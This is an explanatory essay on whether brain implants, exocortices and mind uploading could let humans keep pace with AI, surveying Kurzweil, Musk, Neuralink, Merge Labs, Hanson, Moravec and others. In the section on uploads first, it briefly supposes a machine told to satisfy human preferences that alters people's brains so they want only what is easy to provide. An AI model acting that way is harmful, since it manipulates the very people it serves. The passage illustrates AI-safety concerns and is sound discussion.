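# Will brain implants and mind uploading keep pace with artificial intelligence?

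## What is being compared, and what keeping pace means

Some scientists and futurists have proposed that people could keep up with artificial intelligence (AI) by joining their brains to machines or by copying themselves into computers. They worry that AI will reach and then surpass human ability while human brains stay as they are. The proposals rely mainly on two technologies. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Whole brain emulation, which is still theoretical, is a computer model of a brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. "Uploading" means making such a model of a particular person's brain. Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do.

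The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron adds up the signals it receives from other neurons and, when they are strong enough, fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its fibre to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire and others make it less likely. Many grow stronger or weaker with use, which is a large part of how a brain learns. A single neuron often touches thousands of others, according to Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete connectomes only for small animals, chiefly a roundworm with some 300 neurons and the fruit fly, which has about 140,000.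 The usual mapping method, electron microscopy, shows where the synapses are but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly each one acts.

### Restoring, augmenting and emulating

Today's devices mostly restore functions lost to illness or injury. The most familiar is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. *Crossing the Threshold of Cyborgization* (Grinin and Grinin, 2020) cites a 2016 estimate of about 600,000 recipients worldwide. Implants that read from the brain are far rarer. Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has worked with a little over 30 participants. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement,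 may be eligible, and one earlier participant with ALS already types using brain signals alone. The implant itself remains experimental, and *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) points out that the approval covers only the trial.

Neural augmentation means raising a healthy person's mental abilities with a device in or on the brain. The devices just described only bring patients closer to what healthy people can do, so clinical progress matters to the race with AI only to the extent that the same electrodes and software could later lift someone above the ordinary human level. The most ambitious version of augmentation is the exocortex, a proposed artificial extension of the brain that would work as part of the person's own thinking. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, think that an extension built on the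 brain's own architecture and integrated gradually might leave its owner roughly human in character and values. Wiring a brain to software that works quite differently could change the person much more.

Cyborgisation, the broader term, means the lasting joining of devices to a human body or brain, but it is used loosely. Grinin and Grinin define it as replacing parts of the body with cybernetic implants, yet they also call almost everyone today a bit of a cyborg because of false teeth and contact lenses. If the term is that broad, cyborgisation happened long ago and has no bearing on whether anyone can keep up with AI.

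Whole brain emulation replaces the biological brain with software. The Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the standard description in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute: scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model faithful to the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware.

Scanning a brain at the resolution this requires currently destroys it. Technicians chemically fix the tissue after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under a microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next. To model the parts, researchers write equations for how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, then look for the right numbers to put into them. A map of dead tissue does not supply all those numbers, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording the activity of living brains as a separate capability,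 alongside mapping and modelling. The model also needs rules for how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes, days and years, called update rules, because a copy without them could form no lasting memories. (Sandberg and Bostrom use "update rules" more broadly, for whatever carries the brain's state from one moment to the next.) Running the model takes a computer with enough memory and speed, and a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements. The running program is called an emulation.

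Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis was that people could copy a brain without understanding intelligence. A team with complete data on the components of a piece of cortex, and on how they interact, could copy it without knowing why it is organised the way it is. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought builders would still need theories good enough to tell relevant data from irrelevant, and some understanding of higher-level brain function to test whether the copy worked.

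In the vocabulary of the 2008 roadmap, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. A true emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. Even specialists use these words inconsistently. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he denies that they are, because their architecture differs from the brain's.

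It also matters whose brain the model reproduces. Sandberg and Bostrom rank an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species below one that behaves like a particular individual. A generic human emulation could therefore exist, and do useful work, before anyone could upload themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that whether an upload would be conscious, or the same person as the original, has little bearing on the contest with AI, since uploads could help people control AGI even if they were unconscious or different individuals. These questions also have little bearing on a comparison of abilities.

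### Three meanings of keeping pace

Writers on this subject often conflate three questions: whether augmentation or uploading will arrive before AGI, whether it will improve faster than AI does, and whether an augmented or uploaded person could match the AI available at the time. The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a laboratory runs the first upload in 2040, at a tenth of human speed, so it does a tenth of a human expert's daily work each day. AGI arrives in 2041 and does ten times an expert's daily work from the start. Upload output doubles every year, while AGI output grows by half. In 2045, humans are keeping pace if the measure is arrival date or rate of improvement, but not if it is current output, because an upload then does about three times an expert's daily work and an AGI about fifty times. If these rates hold, uploads will draw level only around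 2055.

The lag is the time between AI reaching a level of ability and augmented or uploaded humans reaching it. In the example, AGI reaches fifty days' work a day in 2045 and uploads reach it in 2049, a lag of four years. By 2049 AGI is doing about 250 days' work a day, so the upload does a fifth as much. Because the size of this gap depends on how fast AI is improving, a lag in years means little unless that rate is also given. Output per day is a crude measure, and the result of a real comparison might differ between mathematics and running a hospital ward.

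The right question of the three depends on what a person wants to know. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, was interested in order of arrival. He argued that if people learned to upload themselves before anyone built human-level AI, fast and cheap copying could bring a sharp transition to a world that uploads dominate, with falling wages and rising total wealth. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is about a narrower period, the first transition to AGI and on to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and whether emulations could reduce the risks during it. An emulation that came twenty years too late would be no use for that purpose, however well it performed, though it might still matter for the longer future, which the memo does not cover.

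Implants and uploading may also differ in whether they could let people match AI. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up the brain's biological core entirely in the long run. If he is right, implants could arrive early and improve quickly and still not enable anyone to match the AI of the day.

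### How the question arose

*Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) coined the word "cyborg" for a human body with added devices that regulate it without conscious effort, so that it can live in a new environment. Clynes and Kline thought it made more sense to adapt astronauts to space than to carry earthly conditions along with them. One of their examples was a small pump under the skin that would release a drug whenever a sensor found the wearer's blood pressure off target. The devices were meant to free astronauts from the constant work of keeping themselves alive so that they could explore and think, not to make them more intelligent or help them compete with machines.

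By the end of the 1980s the comparison with machines was explicit. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to overtake people and did not want to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby-talk. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wanted humans to become "full, unfettered players" alongside superintelligent machines. He dismissed genetic engineering because it was unlikely to bring neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second, anywhere near the speed of computer components. Transplanting the brain into a robot body would leave its intelligence as limited as before. He proposed moving the mind out of the brain instead, and imagined a robot surgeon simulating the brain one thin layer at a time. The conscious patient would switch back and forth between the tissue and the simulation to check that nothing felt different, and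 only then would the surgeon remove the tissue. Afterwards the patient could speed up the simulation and think a thousand times faster. Three years later, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) judged that an uploaded human would probably fare poorly among AIs native to that environment, so people could succeed in uploading themselves and still not keep pace with AI.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, experimented with implants, starting with a chip in his own arm. *Cyborg 1.0* (Warwick, 2000) recounts how, from August 1998, the chip let his department's computer track him around the building, so that doors opened and lights came on for him. *Microchip Under His Skin*, in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket would have done the same. The experiment was no evidence that implants can improve thinking. But in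 an interview for Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), Warwick complained that researchers built implants for people with disabilities without asking how to increase human brainpower, and he described connecting machine intelligence to the brain as "a race against time".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the two routes in sequence, from brain-computer interfaces through tiny robots inside the brain to full uploading. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI and grouped these ideas under enhancing human capabilities. They saw the purpose as making humans as capable as AGI, since gains in AGI would in principle pose no problem if people could improve themselves to the same level. Their AGI performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones, which is close to the definition used here but does not require it to do nearly all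 intellectual work. Because humans would have to match AGI, it would not be enough for enhancements to arrive early or improve quickly. They ranked merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses but doubted whether uploading would be ready before AGI.

The hope is still current. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who can move a cursor by thought. Musk believes such implants point towards a future in which humans and machines merge.

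### AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that plan and carry out long, multi-step jobs, alone or in teams. They regularly complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their abilities are uneven, and they are still weak at open-ended research. They cannot yet do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do, so AGI in the sense used here has not arrived. In parts of mathematics and programming, though, implants and uploading already lag behind AI, because no augmented or uploaded person exists yet.

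## The case that humans will keep pace with AI or get there first

People who expect humans to keep up with AI disagree about how it will happen. Some expect brains and machines to merge gradually as both improve. Others propose an exocortex that would work like extra brain tissue, and others want to upload people before anyone builds AGI. These views rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

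### Gradual merging

Ray Kurzweil has made the most detailed case that humans will merge with AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he laid out a sequence from brain interfaces through nanobots (robots small enough to travel through the brain's finest blood vessels) to uploading. He based it on the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Any single technology slows as it matures, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. In *Superintelligence* (2015), AGI researcher Ben Goertzel relays Kurzweil's answer that a new curve starts after the previous one, and together the curves add up to exponential growth.

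Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and, in 2045, the Singularity, when technology far more intelligent than today's humans transforms civilisation. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps both dates and predicts that nanobots will link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Much of the merging would therefore happen in the sixteen years between the two dates. The scheme is attractive because the artificial part of a person's mind would run on the same kind of computers as AI and would speed up whenever they did. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that even Kurzweil thinks a direct link would keep people level with AGI for only a couple of extra decades.

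The best evidence for exponential improvement comes from computing, but Kurzweil's scheme also needs brain interfaces to improve at a roughly similar rate. The current state of nanobots is one check on whether they are doing so. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes the company's plan to have users inhale charged nanoparticles, which are not robots, through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. The company has tried parts of the technology on mice and has shown a non-working mock-up of the cap. To meet Kurzweil's timetable, someone would have to develop a working link with the human neocortex within thirteen years.

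The sixteen-year gap is also an assumption, and Goertzel expects a significantly shorter one. If he is right, people will have less time to merge with AI before it outpaces them. He still hopes that humans will become more intelligent alongside machines, through uploading and cyborgisation, so that the most advanced AGIs remain closely connected with humanity. But he says this route carries no guarantees.

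Elon Musk says Neuralink is meant to protect people from being left behind by AI. In 2018 he said its ultimate goal was a "long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence", and Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes medical uses as a step towards it. According to the Taipei Times (2020), Musk thinks that without such a link, AI would outpace people so far that they would at best resemble house cats.

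Musk thinks that an implant could speed up human communication enough for people to stay involved in what AI does. In a 2024 podcast quoted in Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, he put a person's output at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) Machines can exchange terabits, or trillions of bits, per second.

Experiments can test whether the channel is what holds people back, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts human throughput at about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather around a billion. If the brain itself sets that limit, a faster connection would bring modest gains. A person who communicated at 10 bits per second all day would exceed Musk's average more than tenfold but still be about a hundred billion times slower than a machine running at one terabit per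 second. The eyes already deliver far more information than anyone can use, so a faster route into the brain might not help much either. A defender of Musk could reply that the 10-bit figure describes behaviour, and that an implant might detect things a person knows but never expresses. Researchers could test this by recording from more and more neurons and checking whether useful output keeps rising or levels off.

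Musk has also made predictions that are easy to check. He expected that a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a professional gamer within a few years (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). A win would show that an implant can bypass slow muscles, but not that it improves thinking. He has also said that healthy people could get implants by 2030 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*).

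Musk no longer treats keeping pace with AI as the only good outcome. He still described AI safety as Neuralink's primary objective when he testified in April 2026, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*. But in October IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thinks humanity could succeed by giving rise to a superintelligence that spreads beyond Earth. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has little left to do. Humans would not need to keep up with AI to succeed in this way.

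Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He guessed that people would either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary side branch, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He preferred the merge because he expected two species that both wanted to dominate the planet to come into conflict, and he wanted a single team whose members care about one another. He thought the merge would probably come sooner than most people expected, because computer hardware and the number of capable people working on AI were both growing exponentially.

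That is a reason to expect AI soon, but it does little to show that the human half of the merge will be ready in time. Altman's definition of the merge is broad enough to obscure this problem. He wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones and search engines steer what people do and think, and that it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. If a friendship counts, the merge is certain to happen, but that would not show whether humans will match AI.

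Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI was joining the lab's first funding round, and that it expects AI to speed up the lab's research. The round raised $252 million. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who anticipate AI so advanced that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains.

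The lab's founders explained their approach in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Today's electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect the neurons next to them. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres through tissue and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. Ultrasound cannot detect a neuron's electrical pulses, so the lab wants to add proteins to neurons to make their activity visible to it. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane that covers the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head.

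Sumner Norman, one of the founders, believes that restoring lost abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum", so technology that helps patients will eventually give healthy people new abilities. The whole case for merging depends on this. The first direct evidence for it will be an implant that makes a healthy person better at some mental task than they were without it. Another founder, Alex Blania, considers such a device as important as AGI, because it would help people understand and use what AGI makes possible. After talking with scientists across the field, he concluded that no existing interface was on a path to that goal, and he expects the work to take many years.

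### The exocortex

Merge Labs and Neuralink want to connect the brain to ordinary computers and AI systems. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose connecting the brain to an exocortex, a device that processes information as the cortex does. The user would carry the exocortex, and over time it would become part of the user's mind, much as the two halves of a brain form one mind.

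The proposal relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex receives signals that it could interpret in several ways, and these interpretations compete. Signals from other areas influence which interpretation wins, so different areas tend to settle on the same object or event. Sotala and Valpola argue that an exocortex would take part in this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for it and the brain to influence each other. The brain and the exocortex would first have to learn from experience what each other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days and more likely months or years, like learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury.

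After that, memories could move from the brain to the exocortex. The brain already moves long-term memories from the hippocampus, where they first form, to the cortex without people noticing. As the biological cortex aged, the exocortex could take over more of its work until the person existed entirely in the device and could be copied. People could therefore begin uploading gradually while still alive. Sotala and Valpola add that the many parts of the brain outside the cortex would also need replacements. They still suspect that a physical exocortex will arrive before full uploading does.

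They make three assumptions: most of the cortex runs variations of one algorithm, scientists already understand fairly well how that algorithm produces attention, and the cortex has a built-in ability to pass information between areas. The first assumption matters most to engineers, who would otherwise have to study hundreds of mechanisms before building anything. Experiments on animals and people support it. When surgeons rerouted visual nerve fibres in young animals to the area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive visual information through a grid of touches on the tongue feel a tickle at first and later something like sight. Mice with an added gene for a third light-sensitive pigment developed colour vision like that of primates.

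This evidence shows that cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input, but it does not show that cortex would work with an artificial partner. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge a long debate over whether cortical circuits share one design, and note that mature areas lose much of their flexibility. For example, an adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision does not regain the ability to see colour. The assumption about scientific understanding looks weaker still, because a theory of attention does not supply the update rules that a learning device would need.

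Experiments could settle much of this well before anyone builds a full exocortex. In an early experiment, researchers placed electrodes in the motor and visual cortex of rats, which learned to adjust the output of their motor cortex using feedback sent to their visual cortex. In a stronger test, researchers would give an animal a device that learns by the same rules as the cortex, wait some months, and then switch it off. If the animal lost a memory or skill it had acquired with the device running, the device would have been doing part of the animal's thinking.

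The most obvious obstacle is the number of connections. Between 200 and 250 million fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and Sotala and Valpola thought that merging two brains would take at least millions. One of the best devices they cited had 96 electrodes, less than a ten-thousandth of that number. They considered closing the gap merely a matter of scaling up and improving existing techniques, and expected medical research to pay for much of the work whether or not anyone wanted an exocortex.

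Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that the owner of a working exocortex might keep human values, which would be an advantage over other kinds of merging. *Coalescing Minds* gives some reason for doubt. It is mainly about people who link their exocortices to share thoughts and memories, and Sotala and Valpola expect the boundaries between such people to fade. They also think competition could favour those who don't mind losing their separate identities. A lone user might keep their values for longer than someone joined to a network.

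### Uploads first

The remaining proposal is that uploads might come before AGI. Hanson bases it on the idea that people can copy a brain without understanding it, which Sandberg and Bostrom later made their central hypothesis. Similarly, programmers can run an old game on a new computer without ever studying the game's code. They write software that reproduces the old machine's chip instruction by instruction.

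Sotala and Yampolskiy compare building a mind to building a house. Someone who wants a sturdy house but knows no architecture may find it easier to copy one that is already standing than to design a new one that does not collapse. AGI developers have to design a new mind, while uploaders have billions of working brains to copy.

The analogy assumes that the copyist can see everything that holds the house up. A builder who copied the floor plan and brickwork but did not know about the steel inside the walls might produce a replica that looked right and fell down. Sandberg and Bostrom raised the same worry about brains, writing that builders would need enough theory to tell relevant data from irrelevant data. Unlike a house, a brain also keeps changing, so a copy needs the right rules for how it changes.

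The neuroscientist Randal Koene criticises plans to build safe AGI and, in Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, considers uploading more feasible and more reliable. The claim about feasibility rests on much the same reasoning as the house analogy. One reason to think uploading more reliable is that it is hard to give an AGI good values. Moral philosophers have found no satisfactory way to formalise what people care about, and a machine that pursued a crude version could go badly wrong. For example, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide. An accurate upload would start with a person's values, including those the person could never have written down.

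Achieving uploading before advanced AI would also give researchers more time to work on AI safety. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest uploading a research team and running it much faster than the rest of humanity. At a hundred times human speed, the team would do a century of work in one calendar year. Its members could test changes to their minds on copies and restore the originals if the changes failed. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that such a group might wield tremendous power and would have to be extremely trustworthy, so the reliability of uploads depends on who is uploaded as well as on how well the copying works.

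Researchers can already begin to test whether a map of a brain and knowledge of its parts are enough to emulate it, because they have complete connectomes for the roundworm and the fruit fly. If models built from those maps learned and behaved as the animals do, Hanson's premise would look much stronger. A fast team of emulated researchers would also require computers that can run a human emulation at many times the speed of a living brain, at an affordable price.

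The case that uploading will come first also assumes that AGI will arrive slowly because its builders must first understand intelligence. Recent progress in AI has weakened that assumption. Developers built the strongest AI systems of 2026 by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, without a finished theory of how intelligence works. Like uploaders, they have avoided much of the need to understand intelligence before reproducing it, so gaps in that understanding may not delay AGI.

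### Hardware for living brains, or slow AI

Every version of the optimists' case needs devices that exchange far more information with living brains than today's do. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, another company developing interfaces, identifies hardware as the field's first bottleneck and estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph's alternative is to send ultrasound through the intact skull and track blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. The physics would allow about a million separate measuring points, or one for every 86,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. That might reveal the broad pattern of a thought, but it falls far short of the contact an exocortex would need.

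More computing power helps engineers interpret such signals, but it doesn't make an implant safe to leave in someone's head for decades. Core Memory points out that the deeper electrodes go, the more they risk damaging tissue and causing scars that weaken the signal over time. Uploading avoids part of this problem because the detailed scan uses dead tissue, but it still requires good recordings from living brains.

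If progress on that hardware stays slow, the optimists need AI to slow down too. In 2017, Altman heard guesses for the year of the merge, or the year AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass people, and most fell between 2025 and 2075. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggested that uploading might be feasible by the middle of the century. An upload in 2050 would come 25 years before an AGI in 2075, but about twenty years after one in 2029, Kurzweil's date.

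## The case that humans will fall far behind

Moravec hoped to be uploaded, but he expected robots to become as intelligent as humans first. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he described four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. The fourth, between 2030 and 2040, would have the general competence of humans. He expected that a person's entire brain and body could be replaced with artificial parts around 2050, ten to twenty years later. During that time, the robots would be designing their own successors.

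The order follows partly from the method he had in mind. The robot surgeon he imagined in 1989 would need a comprehensive understanding of the brain's architecture, and a society that could build one would already have very capable robots. Researchers who slice and scan dead tissue need no such surgeon, so this reason is weaker today. His other reason holds up better. He thought directly imitating nervous systems was slow because examining working brains is tedious, although he acknowledged that new instruments might change that.

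Moravec was wrong about which kind of AI would succeed. In *After Life* he compared learning in artificial neural networks to learning in slugs, and he expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that had to see and move. The strongest AI of 2026 developed from neural networks. But its developers took only a general idea from the brain, that of many simple units with adjustable connections. They did not have to examine working brains in detail, so they avoided the delay Moravec had identified.

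He also proposed in 1994 that the law limit how far people could enhance themselves. Anyone who wished to go far beyond human limits would have to give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth, with a severance payment to start a new life in space. People who stayed could improve their health and intelligence only within broad human bounds, so they would fall behind the machines even if the technology allowed them to keep up.

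### A jet and a living bird

The best-known argument for a long lag is an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Engineers who understand the principles of flight can build a Boeing 747, but it would be much harder to enlarge a living bird until it could carry passengers, keeping it alive and healthy throughout. Sotala and Yampolskiy extend the analogy to uploading, arguing that it may be easier to work out the basic principles of intelligence and build an AGI than to upload an existing mind.

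The bird comparison suits implants better than uploading, because a surgeon who fits an implant has to keep the patient alive, while a team that scans a preserved brain does not. The team's task is closer to building an exact replica of a bird, which may also be very hard because every detail has to be copied.

The usual reply is that people can copy things they do not understand, as when a builder replicates a house. Hanson thought in 1994 that the brain's software "might well be beyond our abilities" even once computers were powerful enough to run it. Machines might still beat people at many specific tasks, and people might supplement their brains with computer agents and private stores of information. But without human-level AI, human intelligence would remain very productive.

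Neither comparison quite fits how developers built today's AI. They set up a large network with adjustable connections, gave it vast numbers of examples, and used an automatic procedure to change the connections slightly whenever the network made errors. After enough rounds, the network could do things that nobody had explicitly programmed, and researchers still struggle to explain how it does many of them. Aircraft designers worked out lift and drag first, but AI developers did not start with a comparable theory of intelligence, nor did they copy a brain. An aircraft company using their method would start with a rough wing design and let a machine adjust the shape millions of times, keeping whatever flew better.

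Yudkowsky's comparison was wrong about the need to understand the principles of intelligence, but building from scratch does have the advantage he described. Developers can reshape a network freely, and they lose only time and money if a version fails. The reply that a brain could be copied without being understood is now much weaker, because training also avoids much of the need to understand intelligence.

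Uploading has one advantage over AI, because the human brain proves that a machine with its structure can think as well as a person, whereas nobody knows for certain how far the present way of training AI will go. If training stalled for decades before reaching AGI, uploading could still get there first. The argument that AI will come first is therefore about timing, and it gives no reason to think that uploads, once they existed, would be less capable than AI.

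### Surgery and software releases

In 2017, Musk suggested that people might need to merge with machines to stay relevant. An article in The Conversation replied that progress on interfaces had been slow partly because hardware is hard to make, and harder still when it has to work with living tissue. It claimed that technology was outpacing the human brain "by a million to one". In a debate with Hanson and others, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Moravec had estimated that information technology was retracing the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times faster than the original.

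These ratios are not much use for predicting a lag, because they compare engineering with biological evolution. Implants can improve without the brain evolving, so the time a company takes to develop its next implant can be compared with the time between AI models.

Neuralink's first human trial shows how long it takes to test and revise a brain implant in people. The company received permission for the trial in May 2023, seven years after its founding, and operated on its first volunteer, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Within weeks, many of the fine threads that carry the implant's electrodes had pulled back from his brain tissue. Neuralink got the regulator's agreement to place the threads deeper in the next volunteer and operated that summer, so it took about six months to try one revision in one more person. The trial follows each participant for about six years. Neuralink must still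 complete a pivotal trial, with more operations and follow-up, before it can apply to sell the device.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 about fourteen weeks later on 12 November, and GPT-5.2 about four weeks after that, on 11 December. These gaps understate development time, since training a large model can take months and laboratories prepare several models at once. But between releases, engineers can test many smaller changes within hours on separate copies of a model and discard the ones that fail, whereas Neuralink cannot try ten depths for its electrode threads in the same person and keep the best.

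On these figures, one round of implant revision takes roughly two to six times as long as one round of model releases, and the difference compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that every round makes a product 10% better, and that AI gets four rounds a year and implants get two. After ten years AI would be about 45 times as good as when it started, and implants not quite seven times as good. The real difference could be larger, because each new implant reaches one person, while a new model can reach millions of users within days, and their experience helps developers improve the next one.

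The best reply is that much of an implant is software too. After Arbaugh's threads moved, Neuralink changed the programs that interpret his brain signals, and his control of the cursor recovered and then surpassed its earlier level without a second operation. If most future gains come from better interpretation, implants could improve almost as fast as other software. But a program can only interpret the signals that the electrodes pick up, so reaching far more of the brain would require new hardware and new surgery.

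Once an uploaded brain is running as software, researchers can test changes on copies, but getting to that point could be very slow. A scan destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record some important molecule might find out only when the finished model malfunctioned, and would then have to start again with another brain.

Slow iteration therefore delays uploads but may not limit them once they exist. It holds implants back for as long as each new generation requires surgery. People with implants would fall further behind while AI improved faster, and could catch up only if AI progress slowed or levelled off.

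### Freedom to leave out the biology

An AGI's designers can choose methods that run efficiently on existing computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an emulation might have to reproduce the brain's low-level details very precisely, which could take far more computing power. Old and new estimates of the brain's computing needs give a rough idea of how much more.

In 1989 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of neurons at the back of the eye. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each updated roughly ten times a second. Programs that detected edges and movement in television pictures, as the retina does, needed at least 100 computer instructions for each result. Multiplying these numbers gives a billion instructions a second for the retina. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the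 volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. By 1998 he had raised his estimate to 100 trillion.

In the 1998 commentary, Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, instead counted links between groups of about 100 neurons in the cortex. He estimated that there were 100 trillion of these links, each carrying around 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, a computer would need ten thousand trillion instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Sandberg also doubted that the retina, a highly optimised and rather uniform structure, was a fair sample of the brain.

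Moravec replied that counting signals between neurons was not a very useful measure, because only the final computation mattered, "not the fuss in doing it". An AI designer can take this advice, but someone emulating a brain cannot, at least at first, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal activity. Zanichelli and colleagues, in their 2025 report on the field, estimated that a human-scale model would require about ten million trillion operations a second, 100,000 times Moravec's 1998 estimate. The two figures use slightly different units, and neither shows how much computing an AGI would need, but they illustrate how much extra computing it could take to copy a mechanism when only its results are wanted.

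Modern chips are also better suited to AI models than to brain emulations. AI developers build their models largely out of matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers, because some chips have special circuits for it. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do close to 1,000 trillion operations a second in those circuits, at reduced precision, but only about 67 trillion in its general-purpose ones. An emulation would spend most of its computation updating individual synapses, which the special circuits would do little to speed up.

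An uploaded human mind would also need a simulated body. According to *Pigs in Cyberspace*, people in sensory deprivation tanks, which cut off nearly all sensation, begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. Moravec estimated in the same paper that a brain could be stored in fewer than a thousand trillion bits, and supposed that the body and its surroundings might take a thousand times as many. An AI of equal intelligence could do without most of that simulation. But the thousandfold figure was little more than a guess, and a crude simulated room might keep an upload sane with far fewer bits.

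The best reply is that an upload would also be software, so it would share many of AI's advantages. According to Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, digital minds could run on faster hardware, copy themselves, pass skills to one another and improve their own algorithms. But Sotala also lists human handicaps, such as faulty rules of thumb and reasoning distorted by social motives. An accurate upload would start with all of them.

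Editing those faults out could be difficult. Human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, while Sotala and Yampolskiy expected an AGI programmed by traditional means to be easy to modify, because its engineers could not manage the project otherwise. Today's AI instead relies on trained networks, whose connections nobody wrote by hand, and engineers often cannot find the ones responsible for a particular behaviour. They can still retrain the network, enlarge it or replace it with another design, but doing the same to an uploaded person would risk turning them into somebody else.

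Moravec thought uploads would take that risk to compete. They would begin by replacing the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses with simpler programs that felt much the same. They would still be slower than AIs designed for a digital world, so they might buy programs from those AIs to replace some of their innermost mental processes. After these changes they could probably compete, but Moravec did not think anyone could still call them human.

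The gap between humans and AI could be permanent. Even if uploading came first and developed quickly, an upload that kept its human design would have to spend computing power on biological details that an AI could do without. This applies to people who want to stay recognisably human, and the gap might be small if those details turned out to be unnecessary. Researchers with a working emulation could test this by removing details one at a time and checking whether its memory, personality and abilities survived. Sotala and Yampolskiy also think that uploads already running when AGI arrived would make it easier to control, at least for a while.

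### Money and people

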